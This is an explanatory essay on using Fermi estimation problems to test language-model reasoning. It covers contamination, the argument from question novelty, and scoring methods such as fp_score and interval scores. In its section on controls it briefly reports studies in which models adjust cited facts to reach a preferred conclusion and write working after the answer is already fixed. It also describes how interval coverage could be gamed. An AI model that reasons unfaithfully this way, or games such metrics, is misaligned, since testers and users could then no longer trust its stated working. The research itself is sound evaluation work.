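# Fermi estimation as a contamination-resistant test of AI reasoning

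## Fermi estimates and contaminated tests

A Fermi problem is a question whose numerical answer the solver has to estimate by combining quantities that are better known or easier to guess. For example, hardly anyone knows how many piano tuners work in Chicago, but most people can say roughly how many residents the city has and how common pianos are, and multiplying a few such figures gives a usable answer. Physics teachers set these problems as exercises, and school competitions run them as an event. More recently, AI researchers have used them to test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The researchers want to measure reasoning, which estimation seems to require. But language models learn from an enormous quantity of text, which includes many of the standard problems and their answers.

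### Where the problems come from

Fermi estimation is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, and the story usually told about it comes from the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. In Fermi's own account, which Backreaction's *Advent Calendar #17* (2011) reproduces, the blast wave reached him about 40 seconds after the explosion. He was dropping small pieces of paper from a height of about six feet, and the blast carried them some 2½ metres. From that distance, he estimated that the blast was equivalent to ten thousand tons of TNT, or 10 kilotons.

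Fermi left no record of how he got from metres to kilotons, but *Fermi at Trinity* (Katz, 2021) reconstructs a possible method. Scraps of paper are so light that they move with the air. Their shift and the rough thickness of the blast wave (about 500 metres) give the peak speed of the air, around 3.4 metres per second. That speed, the thickness and Fermi's distance of 16 kilometres give the energy in the wave, about 1.5 kilotons. Only part of a bomb's energy is still in the blast at that distance. A formula in a 1944 Los Alamos report puts the share at about 15 percent, which implies a total yield of 10 kilotons. The result depends heavily on that share. An early computer calculation put it at 1.6 percent, which would have implied an impossible 90 kilotons. Emilio Segrè, who watched the test with Fermi, recalled that Fermi had prepared a table of numbers beforehand and could read off the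 energy at once. If so, Fermi had done the reasoning earlier, and that morning he only took a measurement and looked up the result.

Fermi's estimate of 10 kilotons was low by a factor of two or a little more. Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon (2026), in *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device*, give 21 kilotons as the established total. Their own measurement of 9.1 kilotons covers only the plutonium core and leaves out the uranium around it, so it doesn't vindicate Fermi's figure. *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (2021) argues for 24.8 kilotons, with an uncertainty of 2 kilotons. The disagreement hardly matters for Fermi's purpose, because people usually judge such estimates by order of magnitude (factors of ten), and 10, 21 and 25 kilotons are close together on that scale.

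The piano tuner question appeared in print later, in a 1963 letter called "Fermi Questions" that the physicist Philip Morrison wrote to the *American Journal of Physics*. *Street-Fighting Mathematics*, Hake's post to a physics mailing list, quotes the letter's opening. Morrison recalled that Fermi liked to invent such questions and answer them on the spot from everyday experience. His two examples were how much time a watch gains or loses on the way up a mountain and how many piano tuners there are in Chicago.

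American schools have since turned the habit into a contest. Science Olympiad's *Fermi Questions* describes an event in which teams give fast, rough estimates of quantities that are hard or impossible to measure directly. Teams give only the power of ten, so 3,000 becomes 3, for 10³. Under one set of rules, the right exponent earns five points, an exponent off by one earns three points, and an exponent off by two earns one point.

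### A worked estimate

NASA's *Fermi's Piano Tuner Problem* works through the Chicago question. The city has about 3 million people, or 750,000 families at four people each. If one family in five owns a piano, there are 150,000 pianos. A tuner who services four pianos a day, five days a week, fifty weeks a year, services 1,000 a year. Dividing 150,000 by 1,000 gives 150 tuners.

The formula that breaks the target quantity into simpler ones is the *decomposition*. Here it is

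tuners = (people ÷ people per family × pianos per family × tunings per piano per year) ÷ tunings per tuner per year

and the five quantities on the right are its *inputs*. NASA's version states only four of them. It takes for granted that each piano gets one tuning a year, an input that Efthimiou and Llewellyn, in *Cinema, Fermi Problems, & General Education*, list as a question of its own. If owners call the tuner every second year, the answer drops to 75.

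An input to a Fermi problem can itself be a Fermi problem. *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues, 2021), which proposed these problems as a challenge for AI, gives the example of how many dump trucks it would take to carry away Mount Everest. This problem has no single correct decomposition. One option is to divide the mountain's volume by a truck's volume, which requires estimating the mountain's volume, perhaps by treating Everest as a cone. Another is to multiply the number of truckloads in Mount Rainier by the number of Rainiers that would fit into Everest.

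Rough inputs can still give a tolerable result because their errors partly cancel. Suppose each of the five inputs in the piano estimate is too high or too low by a factor of two, at random. If all five errors are in the same direction, the answer is off by a factor of 32. Typically, some are too high and others too low, and the answer is off by a factor of about five. (Multiplying the inputs adds their logarithms, and five random steps of equal size typically end about √5 steps from the start, which gives a factor of 2^√5, or about 4.7.) This argument fails if the errors share a cause, as they might if someone overestimates the popularity of pianos throughout.

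The estimate of 150 is surprisingly hard to check. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* lists 350 musical instrument repairers and tuners in the Chicago area. That figure covers every kind of instrument and a metropolitan area that extends into Indiana and Wisconsin, and it excludes the self-employed, who may well be numerous in this trade. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, but the 350 does suggest that NASA was right to expect an error of no more than a factor of two or three. In a contest that asks only for the exponent, 150 and 350 are the same answer.

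Teachers of estimation distinguish between working a number out and already knowing it. Efthimiou and Llewellyn calculate the Earth's orbital speed and then remark that this was not a Fermi problem, because they had copied the radius of the orbit from a table. It becomes one if the student has to derive the radius, for example from the eight minutes that sunlight takes to reach the Earth. *Quantifying Experience*, a University of Maryland course page by the physicist Edward Redish, is stricter. A student who needs the density of grass in a lawn gets no credit for assuming a million blades per square metre, but gets full credit for picturing about ten blades along a centimetre and calculating a hundred per square centimetre, hence a million per square metre. Both approaches give the same number, so Redish has to read the working to tell them apart.

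### How test questions reach a language model

A language model is trained in stages. Developers first run a very large body of text through it, much of it from the web, and adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word. Later stages use smaller collections, such as questions with good answers or tasks that a program can grade. The model keeps only the adjusted numbers, not the documents, though it can often reproduce passages that appeared many times in its training text. Developers usually announce a *knowledge cutoff*, the date when they say the training data ends, but Musawi and Lu (2025) warn in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* that outsiders can hardly check whether training went on past it.

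Test questions are on the web. Science Olympiad's page for its Fermi estimation event links to sixteen practice tests from 2022 to 2024, one of them with its answer key. Kalyan and colleagues gathered the 928 real-world questions in their test from web pages, quizzes and olympiads, so many were public before the test existed. They then put the whole collection online with answers and worked solutions. *Contamination* is the presence of a test's questions, answers or close variants in a model's training data. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, define it somewhat more narrowly as any leak that gives a signal about a correct answer, which generally excludes questions that appear without their answers.

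The crudest form of contamination is a test question copied verbatim into the training data, and it happens even to careful developers. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 and found at least 49.5 percent of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle benchmark, word for word. The Olmo team has since corrected the mistake.

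Developers can find verbatim copies of test questions by searching for matching text, but this misses paraphrases. Spiesberger and colleagues also looked for training items that are worded differently from a test question but would teach a model to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a test of short programming exercises. No published filter they tried removed more than 6.5 percent of the matching pairs. To measure the effect, they trained models on data that included rewritten questions from MuSR, a reasoning test, at a realistic rate of about four items in ten thousand. Scores rose by 10 to 11 percentage points on MuSR questions that had no rewritten copy in the training data. The gains mostly did not carry over to related tests, although for MuSR this is weak evidence because Olmo 3 scored near chance on the related test to begin with.

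The effect also appears in models that answer questions about images. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) reports that these models score higher on the original questions after training on paraphrases. The researchers chose each paraphrase from three candidates, taking the one that shared the fewest word sequences with the original. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that fragments of solutions, discussions and machine-written training text may also point to the answer, even after developers delete the exact questions.

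Training data can also contain a test's answers without its questions. Palavalli and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, on the reference summaries from a summarization test without the articles, and it did no better than a model that had never seen the summaries. This result is weak evidence about estimation, where the answer is a number with a label attached. A model that has learned the relevant row of the Bureau of Labor Statistics table can give a respectable answer to how many piano tuners there are in Chicago without estimating anything, and a search for the question's wording would not flag the table.

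### Why the score is ambiguous

If a model asked about the piano tuners answers 150, it may have combined a population with a guess about pianos, or it may have repeated the NASA page. Reading the model's working, as Redish suggests, does not show which it did, because the page contains the working too.

A model has not necessarily memorized everything in its training data. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) cites evidence that word-for-word memorization takes repeated exposure and is more common in larger models, so a model that saw a question once may have retained nothing useful. In summarization experiments by Palavalli and colleagues, extra training on similar material from outside the test helped about as much as training on the test itself. Some of the improvement that looks like the result of contamination may therefore come from training on similar material.

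If a tester finds that half the questions were in the training data, they cannot correct the score simply by halving it. The model might have answered some of those questions correctly anyway, and some of its other answers may be right only because the training data contained a paraphrase that nobody found. For most commercial models, testers cannot even count the contaminated questions, because the developers do not publish the training data.

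Musawi and Lu respond to contamination by generating new puzzles from a simple cipher. Another possible approach is to use Fermi problems that ask for a quantity nobody has written down, such as the number of dried beans in a particular jar. The model can't recall the answer to such a problem, but it may still reach a good number with little reasoning.

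## What a model could have memorized

The argument for testing models on new quantities, such as the beans in a particular jar, has three steps.

1. The answer is not in the model's training data.
2. So the model cannot have earned a good score by recalling the answer.
3. So it earned the score by reasoning.

*OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asks models for statistics about randomly chosen subgroups in public datasets, such as the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. It uses these questions because one whose answer is already in the training data would test memorization.

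Step 1 is a factual claim that testers can get wrong. Of the 178 statistics in OpenEstimate, 19 describe a whole dataset rather than a subgroup, and some of those, such as the average weight of American adults, are easy to find in print. Renda and colleagues acknowledge that models may have seen some of the answers.

Step 2 holds for the exact number, but an approximately correct number is enough for a good score on a Fermi problem. In OpenEstimate, each condition that defines a subgroup has to shift the average by at least 5 percent. A model that remembered the average weight of all adults and ignored the diabetes could be off by little more than 5 percent. That error would matter under OpenEstimate's finer scoring, but the same answer would get an almost perfect score on a test scored by powers of ten.

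The larger gap is in step 3, which assumes that a model either recalls the answer or reasons. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, suggests that when researchers disagree about what a term means, it can help to say what the term excludes, for example that repeating memorized answers is not reasoning. That is a sensible boundary, but the argument from novelty uses it as a complete definition, so that anything other than repeating the answer counts as reasoning.

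### What novelty removes

A model may carry at least four things from training that help with a Fermi problem: the answer, the inputs, the decomposition, and a sense of typical magnitudes. With the jar of beans, the answer is the count, which nobody has published. The inputs are the size of a dried bean, the capacity of a common jar and the share of the space that loosely packed beans fill, all of which are in print somewhere. The decomposition is

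beans = jar volume × share of space filled ÷ volume of one bean

which is the stock solution to the stock puzzle about jelly beans. As for magnitudes, anyone who has seen a few guess-the-number contests knows that the answer tends to be in the hundreds or thousands, and can say 1,500 without picturing a bean. Filling a new jar removes the answer and leaves the other three in place.

Remembered decompositions are the hardest of these to notice, because a model that applies one appears to be working the problem out. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) describes two hypothetical models, one that has seen three school maths problems of some type and another that has seen ten thousand. The first may have to search for a solution to its next problem, while the second may only have to complete a familiar pattern. The paper defines search as a process in which each step, and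 the decision to stop, depends on the results of earlier steps. A one-line division that the model has seen thousands of times involves no such choices.

There is some direct evidence that procedures carry over from training when answers do not. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated how strongly each of 5 million training documents had influenced two models' responses to 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths questions. The answer to a factual question often appeared in the 500 documents that most influenced the response (for 55 percent of questions with the smaller model and 30 percent with the larger one). The answer to a maths question almost never did, even when it was somewhere in the 5 million. The influential documents for maths questions often contained a method, such as a formula or code for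 calculating a slope, and a document that influenced one slope question tended to influence the others.

Ruis and colleagues conclude that this is closer to a strategy that generalizes than to retrieval. The result also shows why changing only a problem's numbers makes a weak test of reasoning, since the method was already in the training data. It is uncertain how far the result extends to Fermi problems. The maths tasks were as simple as (7 − 4) × 7, and it is usually obvious that a slope question calls for the slope formula, but not which method suits a question about dump trucks and Mount Everest.

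In *Metrics and Mappings*, a psychology study of how people estimate real-world quantities, Brown and Siegler (1993) distinguish knowing how the values in a category are distributed from knowing where a particular item ranks among them. Someone who knows roughly how large American cities are, and that Chicago is one of the largest, can give a decent figure for its population without breaking the question into parts. Language models seem to have at least a crude version of the first kind of knowledge. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) found that the estimates of all 15 models they tested drift towards about a million, whatever the question.

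### Whether remembered inputs count

To estimate the number of piano tuners in Chicago, a model needs some idea of the city's population, which it must have learned in training unless the tester supplies it. Whether relying on that knowledge invalidates the test depends on how one defines reasoning.

In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) define reasoning as deriving information by composing or transforming what is available, for example by calculation or comparison, and retrieval as recalling information with little or no change. By these definitions, multiplying remembered inputs is reasoning. They add that most tasks need both, and that a single accuracy figure cannot show which of the two a model relied on. Renda and colleagues go further and treat remembered knowledge as part of the skill. They think a good test should require a model to draw on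 what it learned in training, much as a financial analyst draws on years of experience with an industry.

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles for AI systems, is stricter. A forum post, *François Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*, quotes his distinction between retrieving a stored template, such as the school method for solving ax + b = c, and putting together a new method from known parts. He regards using a template as higher-order memorization, since the solver has stored the method instead of the answer. Chollet also held that language models on their own could only apply stored templates. Later models have made that claim outdated, but the distinction doesn't depend on it. A commenter on the post doubts the distinction, and sees no reason to think that a pupil who improvises is doing a different kind of thing from one who has merely studied.

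ARC's design follows from the strict view. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Chollet explained that each puzzle is new and requires only what a four- or five-year-old knows, such as counting and the basic behaviour of objects. Fermi problems can't follow that design, because a solver who knows nothing about the world has nothing to estimate from. The permissive view of inputs therefore seems right here, since solving a Fermi problem means estimating from better-known quantities. The strict view is more convincing when applied to remembered decompositions. Estimating the number of beans in a jar follows a template as familiar as school algebra, while estimating how many people are in the air over Europe leaves the solver more to decide.

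A model that has memorized the inputs may also still fail to combine them. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) asked questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" after checking that the model knew each fact. Three large open models, answering without written working, combined two remembered facts correctly only 37 to 64 percent of the time. When the prompt contained the facts (under invented names, among decoys), the models answered correctly every time. This supports the argument from novelty, because combining remembered inputs takes more than recall. However, these questions chain facts rather than multiply rough numbers, and most current models write out their working, so the facts are already in the text when they combine them.

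### A good score from a meaningless decomposition

Kalyan and colleagues asked the question about Europe to T5, an older Google language model that they had trained further on Fermi problems. The answer in their key is 85,090, which is 1,270,000 people airborne worldwide multiplied by 6.7 percent for Europe's share of the Earth. T5 answered 100,000, which scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 is exactly right and 0 is off by a factor of a thousand or more.

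T5 reached its answer by multiplying 10,000 people in the air by "around 10 stations in Europe", without saying what the stations were. It also mislabeled both numbers, giving the 10,000 as the number of flights in the United States and the 10 as the number of people airborne. Kalyan and colleagues call the decomposition meaningless and attribute scores like this to luck.

Luck is enough to explain why T5's answer was close despite its bad working. Fortuna and Bertalanič report that 529 of the test questions in this collection have a usable numerical answer, and that the middle half of those answers lie between 10^1.8 and 10^7.6, or roughly 60 and 40 million. If the answers in that range are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, a program that always replied 100,000 would score 0.98 on about six questions. T5's other published answers make it hard to believe that it had learned the right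 magnitude and only its working was bad. For example, it put the number of cigarettes smoked in all of history at 100, while the answer key has about 10^15.

The example's answer key is also flawed. Its figure of 6.7 percent is roughly Europe's share of the world's land, so the key in effect spreads air passengers evenly across every continent, including Antarctica. A solver who noticed that Europe has more air traffic than that and raised the share to 25 percent would have answered 317,500 and scored 0.81, so better reasoning could easily have earned a lower score on this question than T5 did with its stations.

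### A poor score from a sound decomposition

Sentinel (2026), an online set of 29 Fermi problems, includes the opposite case. The question is what fraction of the Grand Canyon would be filled by the concrete the world produces in a year. Sentinel publishes a model's full response alongside its answer key, which is based on official figures where possible. The response and the key both use ranges, and the figures below are the middles of those ranges.

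| | Answer key | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Annual production | 4.1 billion tonnes of cement | 4.2 billion tonnes of "concrete" |
| Conversion to volume | 350 kg of cement per cubic metre of concrete | 2,400 kg of concrete per cubic metre |
| Volume of concrete | 11.7 km³ | 1.74 km³ |
| Volume of the canyon | 4,170 km³ | 3,760 km³ |
| Fraction filled | 0.28% | 0.046% |

The model's decomposition is sound. It divides the mass of concrete by the density of concrete, then by the volume of the canyon, which it estimates from a length, a width, a depth and an allowance for the sloping sides. Its estimate of the canyon's volume is only 10 percent too low.

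The model gets the tonnage wrong. Cement is the powder that binds concrete, and most of the weight of concrete is sand, gravel and water. The answer key's 11.7 cubic kilometres of concrete would weigh about 28 billion tonnes. The model wrote that it had seen estimates of 4 to 5 billion tonnes, which is close to the world's annual output of cement. Global Cement, a trade publication, gives 4.1 billion tonnes for 2023 and 4.0 billion for 2024. The model also guessed that China accounts for about half of the total, as it does for cement. So it seems to have recalled a roughly correct figure for cement and used it for concrete. That makes its volume of concrete nearly seven times too small. Its estimate of the canyon's size is also too small, which offsets a little of this error, and the final answer is about six times too low.

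Sentinel reports the error as a log bias of −1.78. The figures in the table fit a natural logarithm, which means the answer was 5.9 times too low, or about −0.77 in base 10. A base-10 bias of −1.78 would mean it was 60 times too low. On the scale that gave T5 its 0.98, the model would score 0.74. With the right volume of concrete and nothing else changed, it would have answered 0.31 percent and scored about 0.985. Someone who guessed "1 percent" without thinking about the problem would have scored 0.82, higher than the model's 0.74.

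Even if nobody had published this fraction before, both quantities used to calculate it were in print. The model calculated 10,125 cubic kilometres for a rectangular trench, then reduced this to 30 to 50 percent of that volume to account for the slopes. It also wrote that it had seen estimates of around 4,000 cubic kilometres for the canyon. Its written working doesn't show whether it estimated the reduction independently and got a result that matched the remembered figure, or chose the percentage to produce 4,000.

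### Controls the argument needs

One control is to supply the inputs. If the prompt for the canyon question had stated how much concrete the world produces, the confusion with cement could not have arisen, and the score would have reflected the decomposition and the arithmetic. For any benchmark that requires world knowledge but isn't designed to measure it, Bean and colleagues similarly recommend testing that knowledge directly and adjusting the scores so that a model isn't penalized for missing facts.

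Supplying inputs changes the task and can give away part of the solution. A list containing only a population, a rate of piano ownership and a tuner's workload makes the decomposition almost obvious. When Kalyan and colleagues gave T5 only the facts it needed, the formulas it wrote scored 0.36 on average, against 0.04 when it had to find the facts itself. When they added irrelevant facts to make a list of 20, the score fell to 0.23. The irrelevant facts have to be plausible, so the researchers took theirs from similar questions after finding that randomly chosen ones made the task no harder. A tester who wants to leave the original question unchanged can ask for each input separately, then calculate what the model's own decomposition would have given with correct values.

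Another control is to inspect the decomposition. Anyone who reads T5's working will reject its answer about Europe, whatever the score. Nwadike and colleagues want evaluations in general to judge whether the steps are valid and whether they are faithful, meaning that they reflect how the model reached its answer. Faithfulness is much harder to establish. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) could usually predict a model's final answer from its internal state before the model had written any working, and could often change the answer by altering that state. The same may be true of numerical estimates. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) shows that the order of magnitude of a model's forecast can be read from its internal state before it writes a digit, although these forecasts continued a series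 of numbers and were not Fermi estimates.

Models also sometimes adjust their inputs to suit a conclusion. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one film came out later than another and then the reverse. Some models cited different release dates in the two cases, which allowed them to answer yes to both or no to both. The share of pairs with contradictions of this general kind ranged from 0.04 percent for the most consistent model to about 13 percent for the least. Reading the working is therefore still useful, at least for the better models. A tester can also change an input to check whether the working matters. For example, if the question specifies a canyon half as deep, the fraction filled should double.

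The remaining control is a baseline, the score of a simple rule that does no reasoning. Kalyan and colleagues found that answering 1,000 to every question scored 0.22 on average, slightly above T5's 0.21 when it answered directly. A stronger baseline would answer with a typical magnitude for each type of question, such as a few thousand for anything in a jar. A good score on new questions is evidence of reasoning only to the extent that it exceeds the scores of rules like these.

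Testers can also compare the answers a model gives after reasoning with those it gives when told to answer at once, which is useful but harder to interpret. A model that answers at once may still be combining facts internally, as the models in *ImplicitHop* did about half the time. And a model that estimates better when it writes out its working may just be remembering its inputs better. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced a model's written reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Compared with answering at once, this filler raised accuracy on two sets of mostly simple factual questions from 20.6 to 26.2 percent and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent. To rule out better recall as the explanation, testers have to make the comparison with the inputs already in the prompt.

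## Scoring estimates in powers of ten

The difference between a model's estimate and the true answer is a usable measure of error for one question, but not for a collection. Suppose Chicago has 350 piano tuners and a model answers 150, so it is wrong by 200. If the same model's estimate of the number of cigarettes ever smoked is only 1 percent too high, it is wrong by about ten trillion. The piano tuner error has almost no effect on the average of the two, however good or bad that answer was. Real collections span an even wider range. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) reports that the positive answers in the test portion of REALFP, Kalyan and colleagues' set of real-world questions, run from 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁹⁰.

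Testers therefore compare the estimate with the truth by division. The *log error* is

e = log₁₀(estimate ÷ truth)

An estimate ten times too high has a log error of 1, and one ten times too low has a log error of −1. Estimating 150 piano tuners when the true number is 350 gives −0.37. Estimates five times too high and five times too low count equally, with log errors of 0.70 and −0.70. The choice of units doesn't affect the log error, because converting from feet to metres multiplies the estimate and the true value by the same number. Fortuna and Bertalanič call an answer correct to the order of magnitude if its log error is between −0.5 and 0.5, which means it is within a factor of about 3.2 of the true value. They call an answer catastrophic if it is off by more than a factor of 100.

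### fp_score and the school contest

The scale on which T5's answer about Europe earned 0.98 is called fp_score. Kalyan and colleagues calculate it from the log error:

fp_score = max(0, 1 − |log₁₀(estimate ÷ truth)| ÷ 3)

An estimate loses a third of a point for each factor of ten between it and the true value, down to a minimum score of 0. If the truth is 1,000, guesses of 200 and 5,000 both score 0.77, and a guess of 100,000 scores 0.33. Guesses of 1 and 10 billion both score 0.

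The formula is meant as a smooth version of the scoring in Fermi contests, where, according to Kalyan and colleagues, contestants lose a third of the points for each order of magnitude of error. The contest rules differ slightly from this description. The table compares fp_score with Science Olympiad's *2024 division c rules* (2024) and with a more generous scheme that its North Carolina organizers used for 2021. All scores are shown as shares of full marks.

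| Error in powers of ten | fp_score | 2024 rules (5, 3, 1 points) | North Carolina 2021 (7, 5, 3, 1 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A bigger difference is that the contest marks whole exponents. Contestants round a leading figure of 5 or more up to the next power of ten, so 4.9 million becomes 6 and 5.1 million becomes 7. A team that answers 7 when the accepted value is 6 loses two of its five points, even if its working was only 4 percent off. Another team can be nearly ten times too high and lose nothing, because 50 million and 499 million both round to 8. (On a logarithmic scale, the halfway point between two powers of ten is at a leading figure of 3.16, not 5, so the rule also sends some answers to the further power.)

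According to a Science Olympiad guide for teachers, contestants shouldn't fuss over details, because an error of a factor of two or three will probably leave the exponent unchanged. If leading figures are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, a factor of two changes the exponent 30 percent of the time and a factor of three 48 percent of the time, so the advice is sound, though barely for a factor of three. As a rough human benchmark, the guide also notes that a pair of students who average three points per problem over 30 problems will generally win a medal. They would get that average by being off by one exponent every time.

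### Normalized error

Another common measure divides the difference by the truth:

normalized error = |estimate − truth| ÷ truth

Dividing the absolute error by the true value also removes the units, but it can penalize overestimates much more than underestimates. If the truth is 1,000, guesses of 200 and 5,000 are both off by a factor of five, but their normalized errors are 0.8 and 4. A guess of 100,000 has an error of 99, while a positive underestimate always has an error below 1, however small the guess is.

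*Probing LLM World Models* (Chuang, Narendran and colleagues, 2025) used normalized error to score answers to 15 questions about how many marbles, sweets or coins fill a small container. The true counts run from 13 to 382, so a program that always answered "1" would have an average error between 0.92 and 1. All ten models in the study did worse than that when each gave a single answer with random variation switched off, with average errors from 1.04 to 1,593.

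With 15 questions, one answer about 24,000 times too high is enough to produce the figure of 1,593, even if the other 14 are perfect. The same answer would add only 0.29 to the average log error.

Normalized error causes few problems when every plausible answer is close to the truth. Chuang and colleagues also asked for Ford's vehicle sales in the second quarter of 2024 and supplied the figure for a year earlier. Likely errors on such a question are a few percent, and normalized error penalizes high and low misses about equally. fp_score is too coarse for questions with such a narrow range of plausible answers. If a candidate's true share of the vote is 25 percent, an answer of 50 percent still scores 0.90.

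### What a score has to beat

Kalyan and colleagues tried constant answers from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰ on REALFP and found that always answering 1,000 scored best, at 0.22. They also trained a small neural network to predict a number directly from a question's wording, without decomposing the question, and it scored 0.32. The network had learned something about which kinds of question have large answers, but it did not work the answers out.

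A tester can rescale a score so that the baseline becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

rescaled score = (score − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

Sentinel's *REALFP* (2026), a rerun of the old questions on a recent model, reports an average fp_score of 0.606. That becomes 0.49 when scores are rescaled so that the constant gets zero, and 0.42 when they are rescaled so that the neural network gets zero. T5's score of 0.21 is just below zero on the first scale.

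Rescaling can also change which questions a model appears to be good at. Sentinel sorts the questions by the size of the true answer, and 302 of the 557 answers lie between 1 and a million. Always answering 1,000 scores zero outside that range, so its overall score of 0.22 implies an average of about 0.41 inside it. The recent model averaged 0.67 inside the range and 0.53 outside, so it looks weaker on very large and very small quantities. After rescaling, its averages are 0.44 inside and 0.53 outside. Much of its apparent advantage inside the range came from how easy those answers are to hit by accident.

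Chance also affects pass-or-fail marking. Suppose a guesser knows only that the answer lies in a range W orders of magnitude wide, with every part of the range equally likely on a logarithmic scale. A guesser who always names the middle of the range will land within half an order of magnitude with probability 1/W (or always, if W is less than 1). That probability is 17 percent if the answer could be anything from 1 to a million, 50 percent for a jar that might hold between 100 and 10,000 beans, and 68 percent for the containers of marbles and sweets, with counts between 13 and 382. Getting within half an order of magnitude on most questions about jars is therefore almost no evidence that a model can estimate well. On REALFP as a whole, Sentinel's counts suggest that any fixed guess between 1 and a million would be this close on about 9 percent of questions.

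### Very large errors and incomplete answer keys

Even on a logarithmic scale, a few answers can dominate an average. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a median absolute log error of 1.86 across their 15 models, but a mean of 3.65 and a maximum of 142. One answer that is off by 142 orders of magnitude adds 0.27 to a model's average over 529 questions, nearly as much as being off by a further factor of two on every question.

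They therefore count any error above 5 as exactly 5, which cuts the contribution of that answer to 0.009. fp_score similarly caps errors at 3, and its average is 1 minus a third of the average capped error. A score of 0.22 thus corresponds to an average capped error of 2.34 orders of magnitude, and the uncapped average may be much higher. The cap also determines which improvements count. If a model's error falls from a factor of a million to a factor of ten thousand, its capped error falls by one order of magnitude under a cap of 5, but its fp_score doesn't change.

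There is a good case for capping the error score, because a huge error is sometimes the tester's fault. Sentinel warns that some REALFP reference answers are wrong, including one for a physics question that somebody solved with the wrong formula. A cap limits the effect of such questions but also hides real blunders, so a tester who uses one should report how many answers exceeded it.

Some answer keys record only a power of ten. Fortuna and Bertalanič used 500 Science Olympiad questions of this kind, and note that a correct estimate can then show a log error anywhere from 0 to almost 1. This range assumes that the key drops the leading figure, so that 8,000 is recorded as 10³ and a model that answers 8,000 appears to be eight times too high. Under the contest's own rounding rule, 8,000 becomes 10⁴, and the apparent errors run from −0.30 to 0.70. If leading figures were spread evenly on a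 logarithmic scale, a model that answered every question exactly would then score about 0.90 on fp_score, appear to overestimate by 0.2 orders of magnitude on average, and fail the half-order test on a fifth of the questions. Rounding the model's answer by the same rule before comparing removes these errors.

Zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. Of REALFP's 557 test questions, 28 have no positive, finite numerical answer, and Fortuna and Bertalanič leave them out. Dropping such questions is easy for a collection of counts and volumes, but it would remove too much from a test about profits, net migration or temperature changes, where the sign may be the main thing to get right. If the true answer is positive and the model answers 0, a tester can reasonably give an fp_score of 0, since on a logarithmic scale 0 is further off than any positive number. Adding 1 to both figures before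 taking logarithms avoids the problem for counts, but it makes errors on small numbers look smaller than they are.

### How errors in the inputs combine

Log errors add when a decomposition multiplies its inputs and subtract when it divides them. In the Grand Canyon problem, the model's estimate of the volume of concrete had a log error of −0.83, and its estimate of the canyon's volume had a log error of −0.05. Dividing the first estimate by the second gives a log error of −0.83 − (−0.05) = −0.78, which matches the error in the final answer to within rounding. If the model had multiplied the two volumes, the errors would have added instead of partly cancelling.

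A formula shows how much less the errors cancel when they share a cause. Suppose a decomposition multiplies n inputs, each with a typical log error of s (its standard deviation) and no overall bias, and suppose r is the correlation between any two of the errors. The typical error of the product is

s × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × r))

For the five inputs of the piano estimate, each off by a factor of two, s is 0.30. Setting r to 0 or 1 gives the factors of about five and 32 from before, and r = 0.5 gives almost 15. When a decomposition adds quantities instead, the largest term dominates the total, so a bad error in a small term hardly matters.

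Scoring in powers of ten can make careful working look worse than guessing. In one experiment, Fortuna and Bertalanič had small models list the factors of a decomposition and leave the multiplication to a calculator. The share of catastrophic answers rose from 51.5 to 66.9 percent. Their explanation is that a product of several wrong factors can be further off than a single wrong guess. A model that guesses near the middle of the usual range avoids the very low scores that a model risks when it attempts a decomposition with poor inputs.

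### Scoring a range

A single number doesn't show how sure the model is. Testers can instead ask for a range, such as one the model is 90 percent sure contains the true answer. *Coverage* is the share of questions where the range contains the true answer. A model is overconfident if its 90 percent ranges contain the true answer only 60 percent of the time.

Coverage alone is easy to exploit. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) note in *QuantSightBench* that a model could achieve perfect coverage by always giving a range from minus infinity to plus infinity. It could even hit the 90 percent target exactly by giving an enormous range for nine questions out of ten and an obviously wrong one for the tenth.

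The *interval score*, which the statistician Robert Winkler proposed in 1972, also charges for width. Let α be the share of misses that the confidence level allows, so 0.1 for a 90 percent range and 0.01 for a 99 percent range. Then

interval score = width of the range + (2 ÷ α) × distance by which the range misses the truth

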